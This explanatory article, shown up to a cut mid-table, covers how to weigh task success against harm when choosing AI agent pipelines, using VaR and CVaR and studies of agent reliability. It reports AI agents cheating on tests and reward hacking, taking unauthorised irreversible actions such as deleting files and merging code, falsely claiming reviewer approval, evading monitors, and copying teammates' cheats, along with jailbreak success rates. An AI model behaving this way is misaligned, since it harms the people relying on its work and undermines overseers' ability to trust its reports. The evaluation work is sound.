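# Balancing task success against risk when choosing among AI agent compositions for deployment

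## The choice between agent pipelines, with a worked example

An AI agent is an AI model, usually with tools, that takes a series of actions to carry out a task. An agent at an online shop might look up an order, work out whether the shop's rules allow a refund, issue the payment and write to the customer. Organisations usually deploy a composition, or pipeline, rather than a model on its own. A composition is a particular arrangement of agents, models, permissions and checks that carries out a whole task. Most services allow many compositions, which differ in how many tasks they finish and how much damage they do when they go wrong. The one that finishes the most tasks may also make a very expensive mistake once in a few hundred runs. A deployer choosing among them therefore has to consider both task success, which is the share of tasks a composition completes correctly, and the harm it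 does along the way.

### What a deployer can vary

The most visible choice is the model, and it need not be the same model throughout. A cheap one can sort incoming requests while a stronger one decides them. Overall rankings are an uncertain guide to which model suits which role. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, ran sixteen systems through 555 simulated business tasks, and the model that came twelfth overall, Muse Glimmer 30B, was the best of all on customer support, where it completed 68% of the tasks. (The ranking rests on one run per task, so the exact order deserves little weight.)

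Pipelines also differ in the number of agents and in the depth of the chain, meaning how many agents a task passes through in sequence. A single agent can handle a refund from first message to payment, or one agent can read the request, a second can check it against the refund policy, and a third can issue the payment.

Permissions determine which tools an agent can call, which records it can read or change, and how much money it can move. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently when its tools or the routing between its steps change, so they treat the tools as part of the benchmark, separate from the system they are testing. Their reference agent makes only one group of tools available at each turn, and they audit separately whether a forbidden tool is reachable. This audit matters because an agent that can't reach the payment tool can't make a wrong payment,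 however badly the model reasons.

A pipeline can also include automatic checks and human approval. A check might be a few lines of code that block any refund larger than the original order, or a second model that reads each proposed action before it goes through. With human approval, a person does this review, perhaps only for refunds above a certain amount. Both safeguards can stop harmful actions, but they can also lower task success by stopping legitimate ones.

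Choosing among three models for each of three roles gives 27 combinations. Adding a choice between two sets of permissions, an optional check and an optional approval step raises the total to 216. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) represents such a set of options as an agent graph, a diagram without loops in which each edge is an agent. Each path from start to finish is a possible composition, in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The graph has no separate place for permissions or human approval, though a deployer could presumably add the same model with narrower permissions as another edge.

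### Why harm needs its own score

Suppose an agent pays the right refund to the right customer but includes another customer's home address in the confirmation email. It has completed the task but leaked personal data. Now suppose the agent instead misreads the request, finds no matching order, and stops with an apology. The task has failed, but the customer asks again and nobody loses more than a few minutes. A success rate ranks the first run above the second, which is the wrong order because the leak does more harm than the delay.

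In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right end state by improper means. They re-examined the runs marked as successes by τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline, including handling refunds. The agents ran on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking or Mistral-Large-3, which newer models have since overtaken. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained a violation. The agent had broken the written policy, misstated it, reported an action it had not taken, made up a detail such as a price, or ignored something the customer had asked for.

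That range should be treated with caution because GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own, and many of the violations are false or incomplete statements whose financial cost would be hard to estimate. None of the violations was a leak of personal data, which all three models protected perfectly. The study is good evidence that a success rate can hide many violations, but it doesn't show how often refund agents do expensive damage.

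The business tasks of Banerjee and colleagues are more useful for the other half, failure without harm. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems broke none of them in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in only 66.8%. Meeting every requirement includes breaking no prohibition, so the 24.4-point gap consists of runs that failed without doing anything forbidden. These runs make up nearly three quarters of all failures. Some may have done harm that the task's author did not think to prohibit, but in most failures the systems simply did not complete the task.

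The same benchmark also shows what a deployer loses by merging the two scores. In one transcript, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, the tools it called and their order were all fine. Only a check of the final records caught the error, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Banerjee and colleagues count a run as a success only if it passes every check. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but it gives the same zero to an agent that charged a customer twice, one that gave up, and one that attempted a forbidden action that the tool refused.

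A separate number, the loss, therefore measures the harm done during one run, whether or not the run completed its task. Shabadi and Alur build this separation into their definition of an agent, which takes an input and produces, with some randomness, both an output and a trace, the record of what it did on the way. Task accuracy depends only on the output, while loss is a function of the trace. Loss need not be measured in money. For a drone, they use how close it came to an obstacle, and for a research assistant, how much information it invented. If a service can do several kinds of damage, somebody has to judge how bad a leaked address is compared with a mistaken payment, since no formula can determine this.

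Separate scores can still go together in practice. A confused agent may well fail the task and do damage in the same run.

### Four candidates for a refund service

An online shop has narrowed its options for handling refund requests to four agent compositions, A to D. The numbers are fictional. The smaller losses represent mistaken payouts, and the $20,000 loss represents an incident such as the exposure of customer records. A failed task costs nothing in itself.

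| Composition | Task success | Loss in one run (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | $0 (0.97), $200 (0.025), $20,000 (0.005) |
| B | 90% | $0 (0.94), $200 (0.059), $20,000 (0.001) |
| C | 80% | $0 (0.99), $200 (0.01) |
| D | 85% | $0 (0.95), $400 (0.05) |

Over a thousand requests, the shop could expect A to complete 950 and C to complete 800. A would cause a $20,000 incident about five times and B about once, while C and D never would. B causes losses most often, in 60 runs compared with 30 for A, but nearly all of its losses are small.

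These figures don't show whether the runs with high losses are also the ones that failed. This doesn't affect the risk measurement, because each of the usual measures depends only on the distribution of losses.

### Three ways to turn losses into one number

The simplest is the expected loss, or mean: multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results.

E[L] = Σ (probability × loss)

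For A this gives 0.025 × $200 + 0.005 × $20,000 = $5 + $100 = $105 per request. The means for B, C and D are $31.80, $2 and $20. A shop with a very large number of requests and enough money to absorb large losses might need only the mean, because its average loss per request would settle near it over time. But a composition that lost exactly $105 on every run would have the same mean as A, and few businesses would regard the two as the same risk, because they could budget for the steady loss, while the occasional $20,000 loss would also bring a regulator and press coverage.

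The other extreme is to look only at the largest possible loss. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) calls these two approaches risk-neutral and worst-case, and describes a family of risk-averse measures between them. The worst-case approach is too crude here because it rates A and B the same when both can lose $20,000, even though A does so five times as often. The shop wants a measure of tail risk, the harm in the rare worst runs, that also accounts for how rare those runs are.

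**Value-at-risk (VaR)** starts from a risk level α, a share of runs that the deployer chooses, say 5%. VaR is the loss that is exceeded in at most that share of runs. More exactly, it is the smallest such amount:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest q for which P(L ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, a candidate's losses may exceed its VaR in at most 5% of runs. A, C and D lose money in 3%, 1% and exactly 5% of runs respectively, so each has a VaR of $0. B loses money in 6% of runs, which is over the limit, so its VaR rises to $200, an amount its losses exceed in only one run in a thousand.

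**Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR)**, often called expected shortfall in finance, is the average loss in the worst share α of runs. For a thousand runs and α = 5%, it is the average loss over the worst fifty.

- For A these are five runs at $20,000, twenty-five at $200 and twenty at $0. They add up to $105,000, or $2,100 each.
- For B they are one run at $20,000 and forty-nine at $200, which comes to $29,800, or $596 each.
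- For C they are ten runs at $200 and forty at $0, an average of $40.
- For D all fifty lose $400, so the average is $400.

The general formula averages VaR over every risk level γ from 0 up to α, and Wang and Chapman also give an equivalent version that is handier for calculation:

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_γ(L) dγ, with γ running from 0 to α

CVaR_α(L) = VaR_α(L) + (1/α) × E[max(L − VaR_α(L), 0)]

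The second version takes VaR and adds the average excess above it, divided by α. For B that is $200 + (0.001 × $19,800)/0.05 = $200 + $396 = $596, which matches the count.

| Composition | Task success | Mean loss | VaR (α = 0.05) | CVaR (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | $105 | $0 | $2,100 |
| B | 90% | $31.80 | $200 | $596 |
| C | 80% | $2 | $0 | $40 |
| D | 85% | $20 | $0 | $400 |

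VaR rates A as exactly as safe as C, even though A has five $20,000 incidents per thousand requests and C cannot lose more than $200. It also makes B the only risky composition of the four. A deployer who looked only at success and VaR would see A ranked first on success and tied for first on VaR, and would have no reason to look further. VaR misses A's losses because they all lie beyond the 5% cut-off, where their size does not affect it. A's VaR would still be $0 if each incident cost $20 million. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that VaR is the smallest loss among the worst cases, while CVaR is the average loss among them. They thought it strange that risk managers should so often ask for the smallest loss.

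A is more than fifty times as risky as C, measured by CVaR. Across the four pipelines, every increase in task success comes with an increase in risk.

VaR can also jump when α changes slightly. At α = 0.06, B's VaR drops to $0 and all four candidates look safe. At α = 0.01, VaR is $200 for A and B, $0 for C and $400 for D, so D looks worst even though it has no catastrophic losses. As Acerbi and Tasche point out, CVaR changes continuously with α, so it does not jump in this way.

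A common shortcut for calculating CVaR can mislead in examples like this one. Many texts, including the paper by Shabadi and Alur, also define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. This agrees with the full definition when losses are continuous, but may not when they are discrete. A's VaR is $0 and every run has a loss of at least $0, so the shortcut averages all the runs and gives $105. It gives $530 for B, which makes A look five times safer than B. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR is no better, giving $3,500 for A and $20,000 for B. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several definitions and identifies one that works for any distribution, which agrees with the calculation from the worst fifty runs. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2001) also develops the theory for discrete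 losses, because they arise whenever a model uses scenarios or a finite sample. A log of test runs is a finite sample, so anyone who computes CVaR for an agent pipeline should use the full formula.

CVaR also has a weakness, because its accuracy depends on how well the probabilities of rare events are estimated. Of A's $2,100, $2,000 comes from one event with a probability of 0.005, or once in two hundred runs. If the true probability were half that, A's CVaR would be $1,100.

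### Where the question comes from

In the 1950s, the economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by weighing their average return against its variance. Howard and Matheson (1972) moved from single gambles to sequences of decisions in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) describes as the first work in its field. A Markov decision process models a system that moves from state to state, where each action changes the odds of what comes next. The usual aim is to maximise the average total reward. Howard and Matheson instead maximised the certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision-maker would value as highly as the gamble. When aversion to risk is mild, this is roughly the mean reward minus a multiple of the reward's variance.

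Variance is an odd way to measure harm, though, because good surprises raise it as much as bad ones. Wang and Chapman give the example of flood control, where water levels far below average add to the variance but do no damage. Measures based only on the bad end of the distribution avoid this problem, and the theory of which ones to trust came mostly from finance. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible measure should have, and calls measures with all four "coherent". If one loss is at least as large as another in every case, its risk must be at least as high. Doubling every loss must double the risk. Adding a fixed amount to every loss must add that amount to the risk. And the risk of two things together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, which is called subadditivity.

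Composition A shows that VaR is not subadditive. For one refund request, A's VaR at the 5% level is $0. For two independent requests, the chance that neither causes a loss is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.09%. That is just under 95%, so the VaR of the pair is $200, even though the separate VaRs sum to zero. CVaR does not have this problem. It is about $4,164 for the pair, less than the $4,200 total of the separate CVaRs. Acerbi and Tasche complained in 2001 that practically every bank and regulator had adopted VaR as best practice despite this flaw.

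In 2025, Shabadi and Alur became the first to put the question in terms of agent compositions. They observed that methods for designing agent workflows typically maximise the chance of success and leave risk out, so they posed the problem of finding the path through an agent graph whose loss has the smallest VaR or CVaR. Most earlier work on planning adds up the losses from each step, whereas Shabadi and Alur take the largest loss that any agent on the path incurs, which suits safety or privacy violations better than running expenses. Their algorithm finds a path close to the best without testing every one. However, their formulation treats every path in the graph as a feasible way to achieve the objective, so in the shop's case the search ignores the difference between A's 95% success rate and C's 80%. A deployer who cares about both success and risk needs a further rule for trading one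 against the other.

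## Measuring success and rare harm before deployment

In the worked example, the shop knows the probability of every loss, but a real shop would have to estimate these probabilities by running each pipeline on test requests and scoring the results. This works well for task success, because successes and failures are both common enough to count. After 300 test runs, an estimate of A's 95% success rate would usually be within 2.5 percentage points. The same 300 runs would contain one or two $20,000 incidents on average, and quite possibly none.

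### One run or several

Agent benchmarks typically run each task once and report a single success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this figure does not show whether the agent would succeed on the same task another day. In their example, an airline's agent approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice. Customers in identical positions would get different answers, and the airline might be legally liable.

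Running each task several times allows two quite different measures of success. The first, pass@k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries. The second, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If the agent completes a task with probability p and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.8 and k = 5, pass@k is 99.97% and pass^k is 33%. Which one matters depends on what happens to the failed tries. A programmer with a good set of tests can discard four bad pieces of code and keep the fifth, so pass@k is a fair measure of the agent's value. For a refund agent, pass^k is much more relevant, because every try moves real money and a customer who gets a wrong refusal may never ask again.

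Both measures also depend on how failures are spread over tasks, which the average success rate does not show. Composition C completes 80% of requests. If it has an 80% chance of success on every request, pass^5 is 33%. If it instead always handles four fifths of requests correctly and always fails on the rest, such as those involving gift cards, pass^5 and pass@5 are both 80%, and the shop can send gift card requests to its staff.

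Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with an outcome consistency score. For each task they take the share of successful runs, p̂, compute (2p̂ − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. It is also somewhat inflated when there are few runs, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs.

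### Successes that break the rules

An ordinary success rate includes runs in which the agent cheated to reach the goal. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but counting only the passes without cheating lowered the average to 26.1%. The models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test system's files. Earlier audits of similar tests found far less cheating, with one finding it in 0.3% of its logs and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The models and methods differed, but a deployer should be wary of a low cheating rate from an audit that was not thorough.

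Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. Withholding a permission from an agent is therefore a much stronger safeguard than prohibiting the behaviour in its prompt.

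Counting only clean passes gives a more accurate success rate. But like Banerjee and colleagues' all-or-nothing score, this rate does not distinguish harmless failures from damaging ones, so the deployer also has to score the harm.

### Rule checks and judges

The cheapest way to score harm is a rule check, which is code that compares the agent's actions or the final records with a written rule. It gives the same answer every time, but it catches only what its author foresaw and could express in code. For example, it is easy to write code that checks whether a refund exceeds the order total, but hard to write code that checks whether an email misstates the returns policy.

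Evaluators can extend rule checks by planting opportunities for harm. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added exploitable shortcuts to a set of command-line and coding tasks, designed so that software would detect any agent that used them. The aim was to avoid relying on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. A shop could do something similar by adding a fictional customer with a unique address to its test database and searching every outgoing email for that address. This would give a reliable count of one kind of leak, but an agent that passes this test may still cause harm in other ways.

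When a rule is hard to check with code, testers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent broke the rule. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked several ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks against human review and found that an LLM judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Ambiguous cases are probably more common in customer service. If a customer says "fine, whatever" and the agent then cancels an order, two careful people might disagree about whether the customer consented.

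Judges can miss real violations or flag harmless runs. To guard against false alarms, NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its software found in agent transcripts, but it warns that the software may have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated how many cases its automated monitor misses by testing it on cheating examples that people had found by hand. Because the monitor misses some cases, the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

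False alarms distort the measured incident rate most when the harm is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of serious incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, which would be good performance on most tasks. In a thousand runs of A, it would flag four or five of the five real incidents and about ten harmless runs, for an apparent rate of 1.4%. For B, with one real incident, the apparent rate would be 1.1%. The judge's count would make A look only a third more likely than B to cause an incident, when it is actually five times as likely.

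A person can solve most of this problem by reading the flagged runs, which for A means only about fifteen transcripts per thousand runs. Missed incidents are harder to deal with. With this judge, A would have one in every two thousand runs, so a random sample of unflagged transcripts would almost never include one. The shop would need to test the judge on known incidents, real or staged.

### Severity classes

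Once a check or a judge finds a violation, somebody has to decide how bad it was. Many testers use a few severity classes instead of amounts of money. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, has four: negligible (no real damage), minor (recoverable loss), significant (a real cost to recover) and severe (irreversible or critical harm). An LLM rated 79% of the incidents negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, but nobody verified the complaints.

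That 3.4% is a share of complaints and doesn't measure how often an agent does severe harm. Nobody knows the total number of runs, and people seldom post about a run in which nothing went wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a count of AI incidents becomes a rate only when someone also records the exposure, such as the number of tasks, hours or tool calls. Test runs avoid this problem because the tester knows exactly how many there were.

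### Twelve measures on fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues carried out one of the broadest studies of agent reliability. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics to measure them.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rewords the request |
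| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether it is higher for successes than for failures; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation (compliance); how severe the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but the team used only 26 because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent ran every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, altered the data formats, or injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%.

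Over these two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. They handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded.

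In the predictability results on τ-bench, most models' stated confidence carried no information about whether they had succeeded. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were even modestly informative. With most of these models, a pipeline that asked for human approval whenever the agent reported low confidence would be picking cases for review more or less at random.

For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are on average:

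Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

GPT-4o acted as the judge. On τ-bench, it checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to break a policy. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1.0. A task with several violations takes the weight of the most severe one.

The most capable models from each company had the best compliance. Their violations were mostly of low to moderate severity, and by far the most common problem on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. So success and safety need not conflict when the choice is between models. In the shop's example every gain in success brings more risk, but a shop still using a model from 2024 could probably raise success and lower risk by upgrading. The finding does not extend to other ways of raising success, such as giving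 the same model wider permissions, because Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent setup per benchmark.

There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. GPT-4o is older than most of the agents it judged, and Rabanser and colleagues list relying on an LLM judge as a limitation. Some tasks also contain mistakes. They found that almost every agent looked safer on the 26 good tasks than on the full set of 50, which suggests that some apparent violations come from errors in the test.

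### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score but leave safety out. They argue that safety violations are tail events, so an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so an agent that falls short on it can't make up for that by being more consistent.

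This is a good reason, but it also applies to the safety score, which is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits the worst possible violation in 1% of runs. The weights make this worse, because the most severe harm counts only four times as much as the least severe. If the shop treats its $200 and $400 losses as low severity and the $20,000 incident as high, the safety scores are 0.989 for A, 0.984 for B, 0.998 for C and 0.988 for D. A ranks second-safest, even though its CVaR is more than three times B's and more than five times D's.

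The judge's instructions rate the exposure of personal data as high severity, 6 to 8 out of 10, but the conversion into weights treats every score from 5.5 to 8 as medium. Leaking a customer's data therefore counts only twice as much as an ordinary wrong answer, which would matter particularly to a shop.

A deployer can keep a hard constraint but apply it to a better measure of risk. If the shop can estimate its losses in dollars, even roughly, a limit on CVaR would rule out A, while a limit on this safety score might not.

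### Cheating rates of current models

All fifteen of those models now have stronger successors. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers the newer ones on 17 safety benchmarks. The most relevant benchmark here measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task while violating its purpose. Gray Swan reports how often each of twenty models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

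Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The drop among Anthropic's models fits the pattern in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, where newer and more capable models broke fewer rules.

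The large gaps are convincing, but the small ones are less so because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's estimate. The ranking also changes with the type of risk. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

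A cheating rate measures how often an agent misbehaves, but not how much harm each incident does. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. In a real company, that might set the team back an afternoon or make it miss a product launch. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI has warned that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. A company that upgrades its model should therefore review its estimates of both how often incidents happen and how much harm each would do.

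### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the shop has a perfect judge and sees no serious incident in n test runs. If the true probability of an incident is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A record of 300 runs without an incident supports the claim that incidents happen in fewer than 1% of runs. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without an incident, or about 4,700 runs if there is one incident. Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation industry's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure.

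A pipeline with an incident rate above the bound would have produced at least one incident in more than 95% of such tests, but this does not mean that the pipeline has a 95% chance of being safe.

Composition A shows how easily a test of reasonable size can mislead. Its $20,000 incident has a probability of 0.005, so the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is 0.995^300, or 22%. B would show none 74% of the time. If neither pipeline has an incident during testing, the shop would see something like this:

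| Composition | Task success | True CVaR (α = 0.05) | Typical CVaR in a test without a $20,000 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | $2,100 | $100 |
| B | 90% | $596 | $200 |
| C | 80% | $40 | $40 |
| D | 85% | $400 | $400 |

A now looks better than B and D on both success and risk, so the shop would have no reason to consider either. It might well choose A over C, accepting an extra $60 of CVaR for 15 more points of task success.

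The 3/n rule can help guard against this. After 300 clean runs, the shop can't rule out a $20,000 incident in up to 1% of runs, so it can calculate the CVaR as if incidents happened at that rate. For A, this gives (0.01 × $20,000 + 0.025 × $200)/0.05, or $4,100. That is about twice the true figure, but a much safer basis for a decision than $100. The calculation ignores the smaller uncertainty about the $200 losses. The shop would need 3,000 clean runs to bring the possible contribution of unseen incidents down to $400. BucketedVaR, the search algorithm of Shabadi and Alur, has its own bound on the error from a finite number of runs.

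The calculation also needs a figure for the largest possible loss. The shop has to estimate that figure from other evidence, because no number of clean runs can provide it. The rule only puts an upper limit on how often an unseen event might happen.

If the shop treats C the same way, C's CVaR rises from $40 to $4,040, almost the same as A's. Testing alone can't distinguish the safest pipeline from the most dangerous one when both have 300 clean runs. But if C is safe because it can't access customer records beyond the order in question, the shop can confirm this by inspecting C's permissions and leave the $20,000 incident out of C's calculation.

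### Why repeated runs count for less

In the τ-bench part of their study, Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 26 tasks under normal conditions, for a total of 130 runs per model. If a model had no severe violations in those runs, the 3/n rule would put its rate of severe violations below 2.3%. That bound is too weak for most deployers, and it is also too optimistic because the five runs of each task are not independent.

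Harm often depends on something in the request. If the refund agent leaks data whenever two customers share a name, and this is true of 1% of requests, a test with 26 different requests has a 77% chance of including no such case. Running each request five times, for 130 runs in total, doesn't change that chance, and neither would any number of further repeats. Testing 130 different requests lowers it to 27%.

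In the extreme case, where every run of a task goes the same way, the study has only 26 independent observations and the upper bound is about 11%. The truth will lie somewhere between 2.3% and 11%, depending on how much of the risk comes from the request and how much from chance in the agent's behaviour. Statisticians often approximate this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

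Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, 130 runs give about as much information as 43 independent runs, and the bound is about 7%. The more consistent an agent is, the less a tester learns about rare harm by repeating a task. Repeats are the right way to measure consistency, but a team looking for rare harm on a fixed budget should spend that budget on new requests.

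### The cleanest record among many

A deployer usually tests more than one pipeline. Suppose the shop tests twenty, all as risky as A, with 300 runs each. Each has a 22% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one has a clean record is 1 − 0.78^20, or over 99%, and on average four or five will. If the shop then picks a pipeline for its clean record, it is mostly picking one that got lucky. If all 216 combinations in the earlier example were as risky as A, about 48 would pass the test without an incident.

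One remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each candidate by dividing the 5% error rate by twenty. This raises the bound for a clean record of n runs from about 3/n to about 6/n, so 300 clean runs support a claim that the incident rate is under 2%. To show that the winner has fewer than one incident per thousand runs, the shop would have to put all twenty candidates through about 6,000 runs each, or 120,000 in total.

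The other remedy usually takes far fewer runs. The shop uses the first 300 runs of each candidate only to choose a favourite, then tests that favourite on 3,000 new requests and ignores its earlier record. This takes 9,000 runs in all. The ordinary 3/n rule applies to the new runs because they played no part in the choice. A pipeline like A would have about a three in ten million chance of completing them without an incident. The shop does have to accept the result, though. If the favourite fails and the shop goes on to test its second choice, then its third, there are again several chances for a candidate to pass by luck. More refined statistical tests can certify a chosen configuration with fewer runs, but the same problem applies to them.

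### What the tests miss

All of these bounds assume that the test requests resemble those the pipeline will receive in use. Attackers break this assumption because they search for the rare request that causes harm. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study. In a public competition that Gray Swan (2025) ran with UK AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and about 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

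A rate of 0.3% is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, about 230 would give an even chance of at least one success, and a thousand would give a 95% chance. For the model at 11.4%, six would be enough for an even chance. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer. The shop can limit attempts per customer, but it shouldn't expect its ordinary incident rate multiplied by its number of customers to account for fraud.

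Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is valid only for the exact system that produced the evidence. When the deployer changes the model, a prompt or a tool, the deployer needs to retest the affected parts. The shop may therefore need another 3,000 clean runs each time a supplier updates a model.

The presence of other agents is another change of conditions that can greatly affect how an agent behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. A company that found almost no cheating when it tested its agents separately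 could therefore find much more when the same agents share a message board.

Data from real use can fill some of these gaps. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success and of monitor evasion, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents had merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. These rates are specific to coding, but they come from ordinary work and a known number of sessions, which makes them more useful to a deployer than a collection of complaints. A shop could get similar figures for refunds by first running its chosen pipeline on a small share of requests, with a person approving every payment.

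The hardest gap to fill is harm that nobody thought to score. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, a τ-bench agent that was consistently ruder to customers with foreign names would have had a perfect compliance score, because none of the rules covered it. Of the 3,607 complaints in the collection, 43% are labelled "other misalignment", the second most common of the thirteen labels. Some of those complaints also have a more specific label, but such a large catch-all category suggests that any fixed list of violations will miss much of what users object to. A tester can find some of it by reading a random sample of transcripts without a checklist, including those of runs that passed every check.

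## How changing the architecture moves success and harm

Upgrading to a newer model can improve both success and safety, but many decisions about a pipeline change only how many agents share the work, how tasks pass between them, and which actions each agent sees. Several experiments from 2026 held the models fixed and varied these features. In some, success and harm rose together, while in others a better arrangement reduced harm with almost no loss of success.

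### The same models alone and in teams

The most direct test is *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 600 office tasks in eight fields, from finance to healthcare. In each task, a user asks for some work and reserves other actions for later approval. For example, one user asks the system to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but to pay nothing until the user has approved it. The agents have the tools for both the requested and the reserved actions, so they could issue the payments without approval. Nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it. An average task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible.

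Xu and colleagues compared three structures. In the simplest, a single agent did everything. In a peer network of two, four or eight agents, any agent could hand the task to any other. In a supervisor hierarchy, the agents at the top divided the work and those at the bottom carried it out. Hierarchies with one, two and three levels of supervisors had 3, 7 and 15 agents.

Five configurations used the same model for every agent: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. A sixth put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents. Software checked whether each run completed all the required steps and whether it carried out a reserved action. These are the averages for the five single-model configurations:

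| Structure | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% | 11,000 |
| Peer network | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% | 20,000 |
| Peer network | 4 | 86.3% | 0.8% | 23,000 |
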